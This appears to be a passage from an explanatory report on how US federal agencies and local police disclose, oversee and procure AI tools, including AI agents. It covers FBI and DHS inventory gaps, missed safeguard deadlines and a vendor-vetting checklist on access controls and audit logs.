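The memorandum applies only to federal agencies, so a city police department or county sheriff's office does not have to follow it, even if it buys the same product as the FBI. Local police could still adopt the seven practices, but they would need to add limits on access, because none of the seven specifically requires least privilege. An agency could complete them all for an agent that runs on a department-wide account. Federal systems also need a separate security authorisation, and an agency would more naturally examine that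 account during that process.

### What the FBI and Justice Department disclosed

Federal agencies publish annual inventories of their AI uses. The FBI listed 50 in January 2026, up from 19 a year earlier, according to FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* (2026). Nine were high-impact systems already in use, and none had completed the required safeguards. Outside vendors, which the inventory did not name, had built all but one of the nine.

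The FBI then still had more than two months before the deadline. Hansen, a reporter for the trade site MeriTalk, notes that the FBI described its fail-safes and monitoring as in progress. But the Justice Department, the FBI's parent agency, had published no update by the end of April, and FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reported in August that it still had not done so. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the FBI had finished the work, obtained waivers or kept using systems it should have stopped using.

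In the same month, Katie Noyes, the FBI's chief AI officer, said the bureau had 139 approved uses. The 89 uses not listed in January were not necessarily hidden. Some may have been approved later, and the Justice Department combines widely used tools into department-wide entries, according to Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn’t keeping up*. Noyes also said that a review board tests each use, but the public record contains no test results.

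The Department of Justice's 2024 *AI Inventory* said that information about risk mitigation would be "forthcoming". A year later, the FBI's high-impact entries still showed no completed safeguards.

These inventories contain very little about agents. FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* counts 315 entries across the Justice Department, 114 of them high-impact. Only four are marked as agentic, including PATTERN, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. The FBI's nine systems mainly match faces and other biometrics, translate languages, and identify vehicles. The vehicle tool is the most relevant to the burglary agent because it tracks movements and links vehicles to people, but the record does not show whether it chooses its own searches. The inventories are useful evidence of how well oversight works, but they do not measure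 how securely an agent behaves.

### What changed at Homeland Security

Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counts 86 law enforcement uses of AI in the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) January inventory, 35 of them high-impact. FedScoop found that DHS also appeared to have heavily used the process for exempting systems that the Office of Management and Budget presumes to be high-impact.

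DHS missed the April deadline but published an update in July. It filled in most of the missing safeguard information, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Several other changes made the inventory harder to interpret:

| System | Change in July | What DHS published about it |
|---|---|---|
| ICE licence plate tool | From deployed back to pilot | No reason; DHS removed the safeguard entries, which had all read "in-progress" |
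| Border agency's traveller identity app | No longer high-impact | No reason; DHS removed safeguard entries it had previously filled in |
| Visa records search | No longer high-impact | DHS described it as an advanced search that is not a principal basis for decisions |
| Airport security "Answer Engine" | Now high-impact | Safeguards listed, but DHS marked the appeal process as not applicable |
| ICE translation tool | From pre-deployment to deployed | A start date of June 2025, more than a year before the update |

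The plate tool matters most for police agents. DHS says it became operational in September 2025, so calling it a pilot ten months later raises doubts about whether its use is limited in duration. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to fill in the safeguard fields only for fully deployed high-impact systems. An agency can therefore remove those answers from its public inventory by moving a tool back to pilot status, even while officers continue to use it.

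ICE gave no reason for the change, so nobody outside the agency can tell whether it reduced the tool's use or only changed the tool's label. Reducing its use would have been a sensible response to the deadline if ICE had discovered that the safeguards were unfinished.

The deadline had some effect across government. The Department of Labor told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued uses that fell short (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed systems and moved four others out of deployment. Neither is mainly a law-enforcement agency, and much of Veterans Affairs' high-impact AI is medical.

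An inventory is also only as accurate as the agency's answers, and two audits found problems in the DHS inventory that readers could not have found from the inventory alone. The DHS inspector general reported in February 2025 that the department had at first left out 66 uses, including ICE's facial recognition system. In an earlier audit, the Government Accountability Office, or GAO, checked two cybersecurity entries and found that one was not AI.

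The criticism continued after the July update. In October, *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argued that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards.

### What police forces have learned about buying AI

Local police have no equivalent inventory. In April 2026, a US non-profit held a Microsoft-funded roundtable with leaders from 13 law-enforcement agencies, most of them on the West Coast. According to the National Policing Institute's *The AI Adoption Strategy Gap in Policing* (2026), 44 per cent of the agencies had given nobody AI-specific training. No whole number of agencies out of 13 comes to 44 per cent, so the figure may count individual participants. The group was small and invited, and does not represent American police as a whole.

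One participant's experience shows why training matters when a department buys AI. The participant's agency examined the data behind a vendor's claim of success and found a fundamental flaw in the vendor's method, which it would never have found had it accepted the vendor's summary. The institute does not name the product or describe the flaw. It recommends training procurement staff first, since they negotiate data rights and performance standards before anyone uses the product.

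The San Diego County Sheriff's Office, which has about 80 technology staff, writes data rights, system access and performance milestones into every vendor contract. It keeps ownership of its data and shares access through controlled connections with audit trails. Few departments have that many technology staff, but smaller ones could copy the contract terms.

Britain is trying to do more of this work nationally. PoliceAI, a centre launched in June 2026 with £75 million over three years, plans to publish a register of AI tools in policing. It is running pilots in up to ten forces on sorting and summarising digital evidence. The institute says police AI models there undergo independent tests for accuracy and bias before deployment. Forces buying agents would also need tests of access permissions and resistance to attack, because an agent can accurately summarise an informant's file for an officer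 who has no right to see it.

### Documents to demand from a vendor

OMB's reporting fields are a useful starting point for a police department buying an agent. They cover testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, training, fail-safes and appeals. Most are multiple-choice questions, so the department should ask for the document supporting each answer. From a test report, it can check which version the vendor tested and what went wrong, which it can't learn from a "yes". The department also has to ask which tools the agent can use and which accounts it runs on, because OMB's list has no fields for these.

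TRULEO says its agents run "within CJIS compliant environments", which describes where the software operates. A department's server room could meet every rule in the FBI's CJIS policy even if the agent's account could open every case. The policy also doesn't cover most commercial license plate reads.

"Full audit logging" is just as vague. A vendor could call a log "full" because it covers every session, even if it omits what the software wrote, as Draft One's does.

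| Claim | Ask for | Check for |
|---|---|---|
| "CJIS compliance" | A diagram of every system, supplier and model that receives case data | Companies that the sales material did not mention |
| | A list of the policy's controls, with its version number and who carries out each one | Access controls that the vendor leaves to the department |
| | The signed Security Addendum and latest audit report, including unresolved findings | An audit that covers only the data centre or an older version of the product |
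| | An export of the agent's accounts and permissions from a working installation | An account that can open cases unrelated to its task |
| "Full audit logging" | The complete log of a sample case, with saved results and drafts | Missing refusals, approvals or sub-agent calls |
| | A list of everyone who can change or delete entries | Administrators who can do so without leaving a trace |
| | Contract terms on storing and exporting logs | Delays, extra fees or loss of access when the contract ends |

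The department should compare the vendor's log with the databases' own records. It can do this before signing a contract by giving the agent an invented burglary case, including one search that the rules forbid, in a test copy of its databases.

Vendors may resist some of these requests. The FBI told Justice Department auditors in 2024 that suppliers can build in AI features that a buyer cannot verify without technical details, which the bureau does not usually get. Smaller departments have less bargaining power than the FBI, so several could buy together and share one set of tests. A vendor can reasonably decline to publish a security audit that might help an attacker, but it can let the buyer's specialists read the audit under a confidentiality agreement. If the vendor refuses that, the department should keep the agent away from live case data.
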